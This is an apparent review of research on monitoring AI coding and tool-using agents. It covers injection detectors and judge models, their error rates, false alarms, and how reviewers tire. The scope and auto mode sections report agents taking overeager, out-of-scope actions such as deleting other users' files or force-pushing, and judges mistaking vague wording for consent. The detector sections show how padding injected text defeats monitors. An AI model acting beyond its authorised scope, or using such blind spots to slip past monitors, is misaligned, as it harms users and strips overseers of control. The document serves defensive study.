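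Much of this happened because the network had a placeholder for unknown tools but had not been trained on it, so its response to the placeholder was arbitrary. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, false alarms stayed between 5% and 7%. Even then, with every name hidden, the retrained network ranked runs slightly worse than the detector that ignored tool names.

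New tasks hurt detection much less than new tools did. Abbasi and colleagues detected no change in accuracy on unseen AgentDrift tasks within the same domains. On Zavrak's data, however, the AUROC without content fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when the test tasks differed from the training tasks. This is probably because his tasks use different subsets of tools, while all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set. The rules learned for a clinic's agent would therefore probably still hold for new patients, but a new booking system might require new rules.

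On AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing. The same detectors scored between 0.74 and nearly 1.00 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. The detector that read all the text had learned patterns specific to the benchmark it was trained on. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" appears in 74% of normal training traces but only 5% of attacked ones, an accident of how the benchmark's creators generated the data. In AgentDojo, five stock phrases appear in almost every attack and in no normal run.

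The general measures had a similar problem. They relied heavily on the length of tools' replies, and an attacker who plants text in a reply can make it longer. Adding 1,200 characters cut the order-based detector's recall from 68% to zero, although Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

AlignmentCheck kept its accuracy on AgentDojo, perhaps because comparing an action with a request depends less on the benchmark's design. But Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may somewhat overstate how well it works.

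Even with familiar tools, most alarms were false when attacks were rare. If 2% of runs are attacks, the detector with an AUROC of 0.88 has a precision of only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. Its precision would be 11.7% if the harmless runs were plainly ordinary and 3.9% if they resembled attacks. AlignmentCheck's own yes-or-no verdicts had a precision of 9.6% on AgentDojo with Llama. This rose to 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but was only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

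These tests are harsh in some respects. AgentDrift is synthetic, and its domains share no tools. The trained detectors are also simple and learn from labelled attacks, whereas TraceAegis and Praetor learn from normal runs, so those two might not fail in the same way. Even so, the results show that a high score on one benchmark is poor evidence of how well a detector would work on a company's own agents.

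### Which agents resemble a plant

Many working agents have followed routines more like a plant's than the term "general agent" suggests. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and 16 had given their agent a predefined workflow. In a wider survey of deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One of the agents helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, the sort of job that produces similar traces every day.

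Those figures come from April to November 2025 and over-represent teams in the researchers' own networks, so they may not describe today's agents well. Pan and colleagues also found that teams deliberately limited their agents, giving up some capability to make them more reliable. The regularity is therefore partly a design choice that a company could reverse in its next release.

An agent resembles an industrial plant when it has a fixed workflow, a small set of tools that rarely changes and enough runs to learn from. Agents that handle insurance approvals, clinic triage or routine customer service can meet all three conditions. A personal assistant, a research agent or a coding agent that works across many projects usually can't, even if its steps look regular when sorted into a few broad categories.

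A clinic whose agent sees 100 patients a day would collect the estimated 693 traces in about a week. A programmer who gives an agent ten tasks a day would need about ten weeks, and by then the project and its tools may have changed. Even the clinic would learn only how its agent normally works. If a patient asks today that her records not go to a particular department, no past trace contains that restriction.

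## How much a monitor gains from knowing the task and the environment

If a patient asks this morning that her records not go to a particular department, a monitor can enforce this only if it receives her request. It might also receive the history of the run (what the agent has done so far and the results) and facts about the environment, such as who owns a job or whether a repository is public. Processing all of this costs money, and some of it can contain an attacker's text, so it matters how much each kind helps. In several 2026 studies, researchers varied how much information judge models received about the same actions and counted the errors.

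### Five amounts of context

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on authorised scope. It uses 100 recorded runs, containing 4,897 tool calls, of security-testing agents on ScopeBench, whose tasks tempt an agent to break the stated scope. Five professional penetration testers, all among the paper's authors, independently labelled every call as inside or outside the scope after seeing the full record up to that point. A majority judged 7.7% of the calls, or about 377, to be violations.

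In one example, modelled on a real run, a user's instructions limited an agent in a helpdesk system to reading the tickets that an analyst's account could see, and forbade it to change who owned a ticket. Search results suggested that there was a hidden ticket. The agent proposed assigning that ticket to the analyst, using a listed function marked as an undocumented helper for operations staff only. The mark was a warning sign, but the user's instructions specifically ruled out changing a ticket's owner.

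Eight judge models then ruled on every call under five conditions, each adding to the one before:

1. a fixed policy, the same for every task, and the proposed call;
2. the user's request;
3. the agent's earlier tool calls;
4. summaries of what those calls returned;
5. the full record, with complete results and the agent's reasoning.

That made 195,880 rulings, at a cost of about $812. Because the runs were recordings, a block never changed what the agent did next.

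### What the request adds

With the fixed policy alone, median recall was 0.5%, so a typical judge caught about two of the 377 violations. When the judges also had the user's request, recall rose to between 60% and 94%. Later additions helped much less.

Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy can't enforce scope, because the user's instruction sets the scope. They are probably right, but their test exaggerates how much the judge gains from seeing the instruction. Under their policy, the judge should allow a call that stays within what "the instruction" permits and deny one that the instruction excludes. In the first condition the judge never receives the instruction, so it has almost nothing to apply. A company that relied on a fixed policy would include specific prohibitions, such as "never change who owns a ticket". That rule would have blocked the helpdesk call, but it would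 also block reassignments that a user had asked for.

Fixed rules can work well when the verdict doesn't depend on the user. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested rules such as "permanently deletes data" on synthetic tool calls. His company, Agent Approve, builds a product that uses such rules. Most of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. They didn't see the user's request, yet the eight best caught 85% to 90% of the hazards using one-sentence definitions.

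Adding examples and counterexamples to the definitions raised the recall of one model, Jev 1.14, from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. But Beno's labels only record what an action does, so a judge can score well by recognising a deletion without knowing whether the user wanted anything deleted.

### Earlier actions help some judges and harm others

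The table gives recall and precision, in percent, for three of the judges that Caldwell and colleagues tested. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

| What the judge received | GLM-5.2: recall | GLM-5.2: precision | Claude Opus 4.8: recall | Claude Opus 4.8: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and proposed call | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 54.5 | 0.5 | 40.0 |
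| The above and the request | 78.8 | 40.3 | 94.2 | 38.6 | 80.8 | 42.0 |
| The above and earlier calls | 87.2 | 50.1 | 86.0 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 58.3 |
| The above and summaries of results | 86.3 | 50.7 | 85.5 | 44.5 | 40.3 | 59.2 |
| Full record | 86.2 | 52.9 | 84.1 | 46.1 | 43.6 | 58.2 |

GLM-5.2 improved on both measures when it received the earlier calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 81% to 43%. It missed about 216 violations instead of 72, but raised about 115 false alarms instead of 420. The history seems to have made it more lenient in general, perhaps because a long series of routine calls makes the next one look routine too, though the experiment doesn't test this.

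Claude Opus 4.8 moved in the same direction, but much less. The earlier calls reduced both recall and precision for three others (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Nemotron-3-Ultra). In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also found that monitors often perform better with less information, in tests where agents tried to do damage undetected.

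Claude Opus 4.8, given the request and no history, had the highest recall in the experiment. Caldwell and colleagues recommend this combination, which cost $4.20 per thousand calls, where a single missed violation would be very damaging. With the full record, the same judge caught fewer violations and cost $17.64 per thousand calls. For cheaper everyday use, they recommend GLM-5.2 with the earlier calls, at $3.22 per thousand.

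Each combination was run only once, so differences of a point or two in the table may be noise. Nobody tried to deceive the judges, but in real use tool outputs can contain hostile text, which might make the results in the last two rows worse than they are here.

### Where the experts disagreed

To compare the judges with people, Caldwell and colleagues used F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high:

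F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 with the full record scored 0.66, the highest of any judge. The experts averaged 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the other four, with a range from 0.63 to 0.89. The best judge therefore scored above the lowest expert, though the comparison isn't exact because the judges were scored against the majority of all five experts.

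All five experts agreed on 88.1% of the calls. They split on the other 11.9%, about 583 calls, which is more than the 377 that the majority considered violations. So when one expert saw a violation, at least one other usually disagreed.

This disagreement is a problem for anyone specifying scope. The experts had the same written instructions and record, so more context wouldn't have settled these cases. A policy enforced by code has to decide every one of them, and some competent professional will think each decision wrong. A solver like the one in ActGov can confirm that the policy meets a stated requirement, but the experts disagree about what the requirement should be.

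Plant engineers rarely face this kind of disagreement. They can argue about whether a rule is wise, but the plant has a signal that shows whether the filter is being washed. With an agent, the user could settle the likely disputes before work starts, or a monitor could refer disputed cases to her. A monitor that can only allow or block actions hides the disagreement, and its designers shouldn't expect a near-perfect score against labels that the experts can't reproduce.

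### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published its own tests of auto mode's judge, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in March 2026. The judge's first pass is a quick yes-or-no filter, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Proper actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
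| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

The 17% is nine misses out of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Still, these were real actions by an agent trying to help, which makes them more relevant to everyday use than the synthetic set.

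Auto mode's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, much like the judges in the third condition of ScopeJudge. With those inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 43% of violations in ScopeJudge and 83% in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different cases, so the gap has no single explanation, but the detailed block rules in Anthropic's prompt may account for some of it. No single recall figure for a judge model holds for every prompt and every kind of work.

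Anthropic also varied what the judge could read. When the judge saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer overeager actions than in any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that the judge did worse with the full transcript because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the verdict. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons.

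Without the request, the judges in ScopeJudge allowed nearly everything, while Anthropic's judge blocked too much. The likely reason for the difference is that the prohibitions come from different places. In ScopeJudge they are in the request, so a judge that can't see it has nothing to enforce. Anthropic's auto mode has more than twenty block rules of its own, and the user's messages mainly grant exceptions to them. Whether knowing the request improves recall or reduces false alarms therefore depends on what the monitor does by default.

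### Why 17% of overeager actions passed

To block an overeager action, the judge has to recognise that it is dangerous and that the user hasn't agreed to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to.

Some of these errors came from treating a goal as permission for a method, as when "clean up the PR" seemed to authorise a force-push. Others came from extending an earlier approval to a new action, although, as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". Suppose a user lets the agent delete one old database in the morning, perhaps after checking what was in it. If the agent proposes deleting another in the afternoon, the judge might wrongly take the morning's approval to cover that one too.

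In both cases the judge found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered everything the action would do. Valid consent has to cover the operation, the target and the extent of the possible damage. The judge needs the user's messages to assess this, but it can also misread them. The version without user messages missed the fewest overeager actions, which fits this explanation because it had no user's words to mistake for consent.

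Requiring users to name every operation and target would prevent many of these errors, but it would also block a lot of work they had clearly requested in less exact terms. Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action.

### When the request leaves the scope out

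Knowing the request helps a monitor less if the request doesn't specify the scope. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode let through 81.0% of out-of-scope actions on their 128 ambiguous requests. Some of these actions never reached the judge, but it allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the proper ones. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to a fundamentally different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

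Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 requests to find out where such errors come from. They recorded the actions that Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code proposed, and had judges rule on the same actions again with different information.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't specify whose files to delete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

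Some of these misses are debatable. A colleague given the same request might also have deleted someone else's files. But a careful colleague would probably have asked first, and the deletion would be unauthorised under auto mode's own consent rule.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a particular user and project. They gave each product's own judge both the original and the expanded requests. The range for Codex covers two runs.

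| Product | Misses: original request | Misses: scope stated | Proper actions blocked: original request | Proper actions blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell for all three products. A judge that only became stricter would miss less but raise more false alarms, so the drop in both is good evidence that the sentence gave the judges information they had lacked. The size of the gain is a best case, though, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, and a real user would forget some limits and get others wrong.

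Using a stronger model did not make up for leaving out that sentence. With the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model in Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model, and Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the second-pass requests. Claude Code blocks an action when its judge returns no verdict. In another test, it also blocked more proper actions, 134 out of 224 compared with 23 before.

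Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. With the original requests, 13 to 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed any action that the answer key marked as out of scope, so the judges had nothing to catch. Agents did much worse in ScopeBench, where they broke limits that the user had stated clearly, probably because its tasks make the forbidden route the easiest way to succeed. In the rerun tasks, by contrast, an agent could delete stale files without touching a colleague's.

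Codex's judge also made the reverse of auto mode's error of misreading consent, allowing some actions even though it had rated the user's authorisation as low. It rates authorisation and the action's risk separately. In the second run with the scope stated, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

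### What facts about the environment add

Even a complete statement of scope may not be enough to judge an action. If the user says "cancel only my own jobs" and the agent proposes cancelling job 48213, a judge given only the job number can't determine whose job it is.

Yang and colleagues measured this gain with nine judge models under a common procedure. The miss rate on out-of-scope job cancellations was 55% with the original requests and 60% with the scope stated, so stating the scope did not help by itself. The miss rate fell to 4% when the judges could also read the results of the agent's earlier queries, which list each job's owner.

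The "current facts", such as each target's owner and status, were equally unhelpful without the rule. The table covers all 143 out-of-scope actions, with results pooled across the models.

| What the judge received | Misses: original request | Misses: scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The above and tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The above and current facts about the targets | 59% | 1% |

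The fact that a file belongs to Maria doesn't show that deleting it is wrong unless the job was limited to the user's own files. Likewise, a monitor can apply the wash pump rule only if it has both the rule and the signal that shows which phase the plant is in. Without the rule, the extra facts had one benefit, which was to cut the share of proper actions blocked from 25% to 16%. But these figures are averages, and the results differed widely between models. With the original requests, both additions together cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

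Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode, a product already in use, by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find out which ones the judge would miss (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic reports that it strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether there is unsaved work, along with rules for handling data.

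Apollo then tested the judge again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The judge caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is a useful gain, and because the judge also improved on unseen attacks, it probably hadn't just learned to recognise the examples. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of misses in ordinary use.

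The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the facts, because Anthropic changed the rules at the same time. A new rule about public repositories could matter as much as knowing which repositories are public. Anthropic's account also gives no false positive rate for the strengthened judge, which could have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions overall.

There is still no clean controlled test of how much a monitor gains from knowing the environment. Caldwell and colleagues tested the request and the history by keeping the actions fixed and adding one kind of information at a time. Yang and colleagues come closest to doing the same for the environment, but they added the current facts only after the tool results, which already contained many of them. With the tool results included and the scope stated, the miss rate was already 2%, which left little room for improvement.

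Their facts also concern individual targets, such as the owner of one job, while operators of auto mode mostly describe lasting features of the company, such as which machines are live and which storage belongs to it. Apollo Research lists several boundaries of this kind that monitors need to get right, including the one between development and deployment. Beno calls the value of trusted project context, such as the official repository and the permitted collaborators, an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to have a judge rule on every action in one set of recorded actions, with and without the company's description of its environment, while keeping the request, the history and the rules the same.

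## How many false alarms people and agents can absorb

For everyday use, Caldwell and colleagues recommend a judge whose alarms were right about half the time on tasks designed to tempt agents out of scope. Violations are probably much rarer in ordinary work, in which case the same judge would raise many more false alarms for each real one. Whether that is tolerable depends on who has to handle the false alarms and how much trouble each one causes.

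### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, the share of people who have the disease.

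Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A monitor that caught both intrusions and had a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Recall affects the share of real alarms much less. At that lower false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the monitor caught only 70% of intrusions.

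The same calculation works for an agent's tool calls. If b is the base rate, the share of calls that are violations, then

precision = (b × recall) ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, b was 7.7%. GLM-5.2, when given the request and earlier calls, had a recall of 87% and a precision of 50%, which implies a false positive rate of 7.2%. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 calls if 770 were violations, as in ScopeJudge, or if only ten were. It also includes auto mode's judge, using the 83% recall and 0.4% false positive rate from Anthropic's tests.

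| Judge | Violations | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 770 | 670 | 665 | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 | 8.7 | 719 | 1.2% |
| Auto mode's judge | 770 | 639 | 37 | 95% |
| Auto mode's judge | 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The rate of ten in 10,000 calls is assumed, not measured. If it is roughly right, GLM-5.2 would raise about 83 false alarms for every real one, and auto mode's judge about five. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had the same problem when 2% of runs were attacks.

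A developer can improve a judge's precision by sending it fewer harmless actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. If all ten violations were among those 720, a judge with auto mode's error rates would raise about three false alarms instead of 40, and its precision would be about 75%. This estimate is optimistic, because some violations would happen inside the sandbox, where nobody would check them. The false positive rate would probably also be higher, because the 720 would include a larger share of borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

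Small error rates also add up over a session. If the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of proper calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 checked calls is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

At GLM-5.2's rate of 7.2%, almost every session with 100 checked calls would contain a false block. In practice, errors probably cluster, since a judge that is wrong about one company server may misjudge every call that uses it. Fewer sessions would then have false blocks, but each affected session would have more of them. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, had at least one denial. That figure includes correct denials, so false blocks affected fewer than 10% of sessions there, perhaps because many sessions have far fewer than 100 checked calls.

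### Setting the number of alarms first

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) measured how much 11 detectors for industrial plants could catch with a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. Blakely chose this limit before seeing any results. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1% rate means about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 at 1%.

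He tested them on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He added the same kinds of synthetic attack to both datasets, scaled to each sensor's normal range. The table gives the percentage of tampered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, for the seven attacks he could apply to both datasets.

| Attack | Classical statistics: simulator | Classical statistics: real plant | Neural networks: simulator | Neural networks: real plant |
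|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 100 | 100 | 1 | 12 |
| Pushing a control loop towards instability | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Moving related readings together | 100 | 100 | 41 | 2 |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 100 | 100 | 79 | 0 |
| Replaying old readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

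The neural networks looked useful on the simulator but caught very little on the real plant. The best classical detectors mostly performed as well on the plant as on the simulator, but they nearly stopped detecting the flow oscillation. No detector of either type caught the replayed readings at this budget, on the simulator or the plant.

Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other, but about 22% of pairs of detectors changed order in the ranking. Whether the association is statistically significant depends on how Blakely pools the results, so he claims only that the association is positive. An engineer could reasonably use a simulator to draw up a shortlist of detectors, but not to predict how many attacks a detector will catch.

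The study can't show that simulation itself caused the gap, because the two processes differ in other ways. Both processes ran almost entirely at a steady state, and the attacks did not adapt to the detectors. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the detectors might raise more than three false alarms a day in use.

A company with many agents needs a much lower false positive rate. If 1,000 programmers each run an agent that makes 100 checked calls a day, a rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms a day. A security team with time to review ten a day would need a rate of 0.01%.

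### Facade: ten audits a day

Google has run a monitor on a budget of this size since 2018. It looks for employees who misuse their access and for intruders who have taken over an employee's account. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), who describe the monitor in *Facade*, calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts, which a typical security team could not handle.

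Facade scores each event in context. One neural network summarises the employee from facts such as her type of job, whom she meets and whose code she reviews. Another summarises the document, database table or internal website from the people who have opened it before. During training, the system learns to place the summaries of real employee and resource pairs close together and those of randomly shuffled pairs far apart, and it needs no examples of attacks. When an employee later opens a document, the anomaly score is the distance between the two summaries.

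Kantchelian and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training ranks events by lift, the measure that Hudani and colleagues used to score plant rules. An event is suspicious if its lift is low, meaning the action is rarer in that context than in general. Opening a rarely opened document is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it is if the person has no connection with the document's usual readers.

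Facade then reduces the number of alarms in two ways. It ignores an odd event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. Ignoring these events cut the lowest false positive rates for requests to internal websites and services by a factor of more than 20. Facade also combines each person's activity over a week into one score, so an analyst investigates a person once instead of reading dozens of separate events.

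To test Facade, 15 Google employees played the part of attackers and spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device. If analysts audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would find three or four of the 15. Keeping Facade's false positive rate below 0.01% means missing most of the attackers. Even at that rate, most audits would be of innocent people, since ten a day for two weeks is up to 140 audits and only about one in 40 would find an attacker.

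Ten audits a day is few enough for analysts to finish. But Axelsson feared that operators would learn to ignore alarms if too many of them were false, even when they had time to investigate them all. The Google test doesn't show whether this happens, because Kantchelian and colleagues assume that analysts recognise every attacker they audit.

Facade also can't detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday work. As built, it doesn't apply to AI agents, because it describes people through their colleagues and an agent has no meetings or manager. Kantchelian and colleagues think the training method could be adapted, but they don't yet know how best to describe an agent.

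### What people do with permission prompts

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff would tolerate. He relied on research from power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. Staying attentive to permission prompts for coding agents is harder, because nearly all of them concern proper actions.

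Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's figures from March 2026, and 97% according to its figures from August. Careful users could also approve this many. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at plans, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

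An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

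The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both together would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the test differed from normal work in ways that may have favoured it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous commands were also obvious. People have more of an advantage with a request like "clean up old branches", because the user knows what she meant and the judge has to infer it. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, so the comparison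 covers only the dangerous commands they missed. Still, these objections seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it is so large.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so those in auto mode may have had safer tasks.

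People approve bad actions because they lack information, as well as because of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Adding detail may not help, because developers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing such information when they were tired or short of time.

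Sending more actions to a person can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose an agent commits ten violations. One monitor refers 20 actions to a reviewer, including eight of the violations, and another refers 200, including all ten. If the reviewer catches 17% of the violations in the short list and 5% in the long one, as Anthropic's figures might suggest, she stops an average of 1.4 violations with the first monitor and 0.5 with the second.

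### Why an agent can absorb more false blocks than a plant

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a mistaken block usually leads to no more than "a single retry".

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 proper calls in a day and the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, or 400. If each false block delays an agent by ten seconds, the total is a little over an hour of computer time, spread across many sessions. If a person has to spend a minute on each one, the total is nearly seven hours of work.

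A plant has fewer ways than an agent to try again after a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly shuts down a boiler, somebody may have to inspect it, restart it and wait for it to heat up, and the plant may lose production. Engineers therefore have good reason to send uncertain alarms to an operator instead of letting a monitor stop the process. Some agent actions are just as awkward to delay, such as a payment due that afternoon or an urgent security fix.

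Retrying is also less safe when the block was correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. The alternative may do the same harm. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Similar attempts would probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure should be lower. Caldwell and colleagues warn that a judge with no record of earlier calls is especially easy to probe this way.

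Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Three independent false blocks in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%, so reaching the three-block limit suggests that the judge is making a systematic error or that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't. When no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead, and a whole night's work can be lost to false alarms.

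### Exceptions that nobody removes

People who tire of false alarms often write an exception so that the same alarm won't come back. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studies such exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

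One rule raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component used to manage backup copies of files. Backup software loads it, but so does ransomware before it encrypts a disk. The rule has had 27 exceptions, of which 24 remain. One of these covers every program in the "Program Files" folder, with a comment that users should replace the folder with the exact applications they run. The broad exception has been in the maintainers' copy for three and a half years, so anyone who installs the rule unchanged gets it.

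Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because analysts usually reconsider a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exception stops the alarm. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique, though there were only 71 such exceptions.

Of the exceptions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would accept a program that an attacker without special privileges could create, often just by choosing the right filename. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't look for attackers who had exploited these exceptions, and a long-lived exception may still be correct. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a company that tunes rules for its own network may behave differently. One person checked a sample of the classifications by hand and couldn't decide on 22.5% of the sample.

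Users of coding agents accumulate permissions in a similar way. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Auto mode suspends such rules only until the user leaves it.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exception a review date, starting with the 12.3% of file exceptions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to use. An exception can also end automatically when the temporary fact it depends on changes. For example, the wash pump may run outside washing while a work order is open, and the permission ends when the mechanic closes the order. Similarly, each lease IntentCap gives an agent expires after use.
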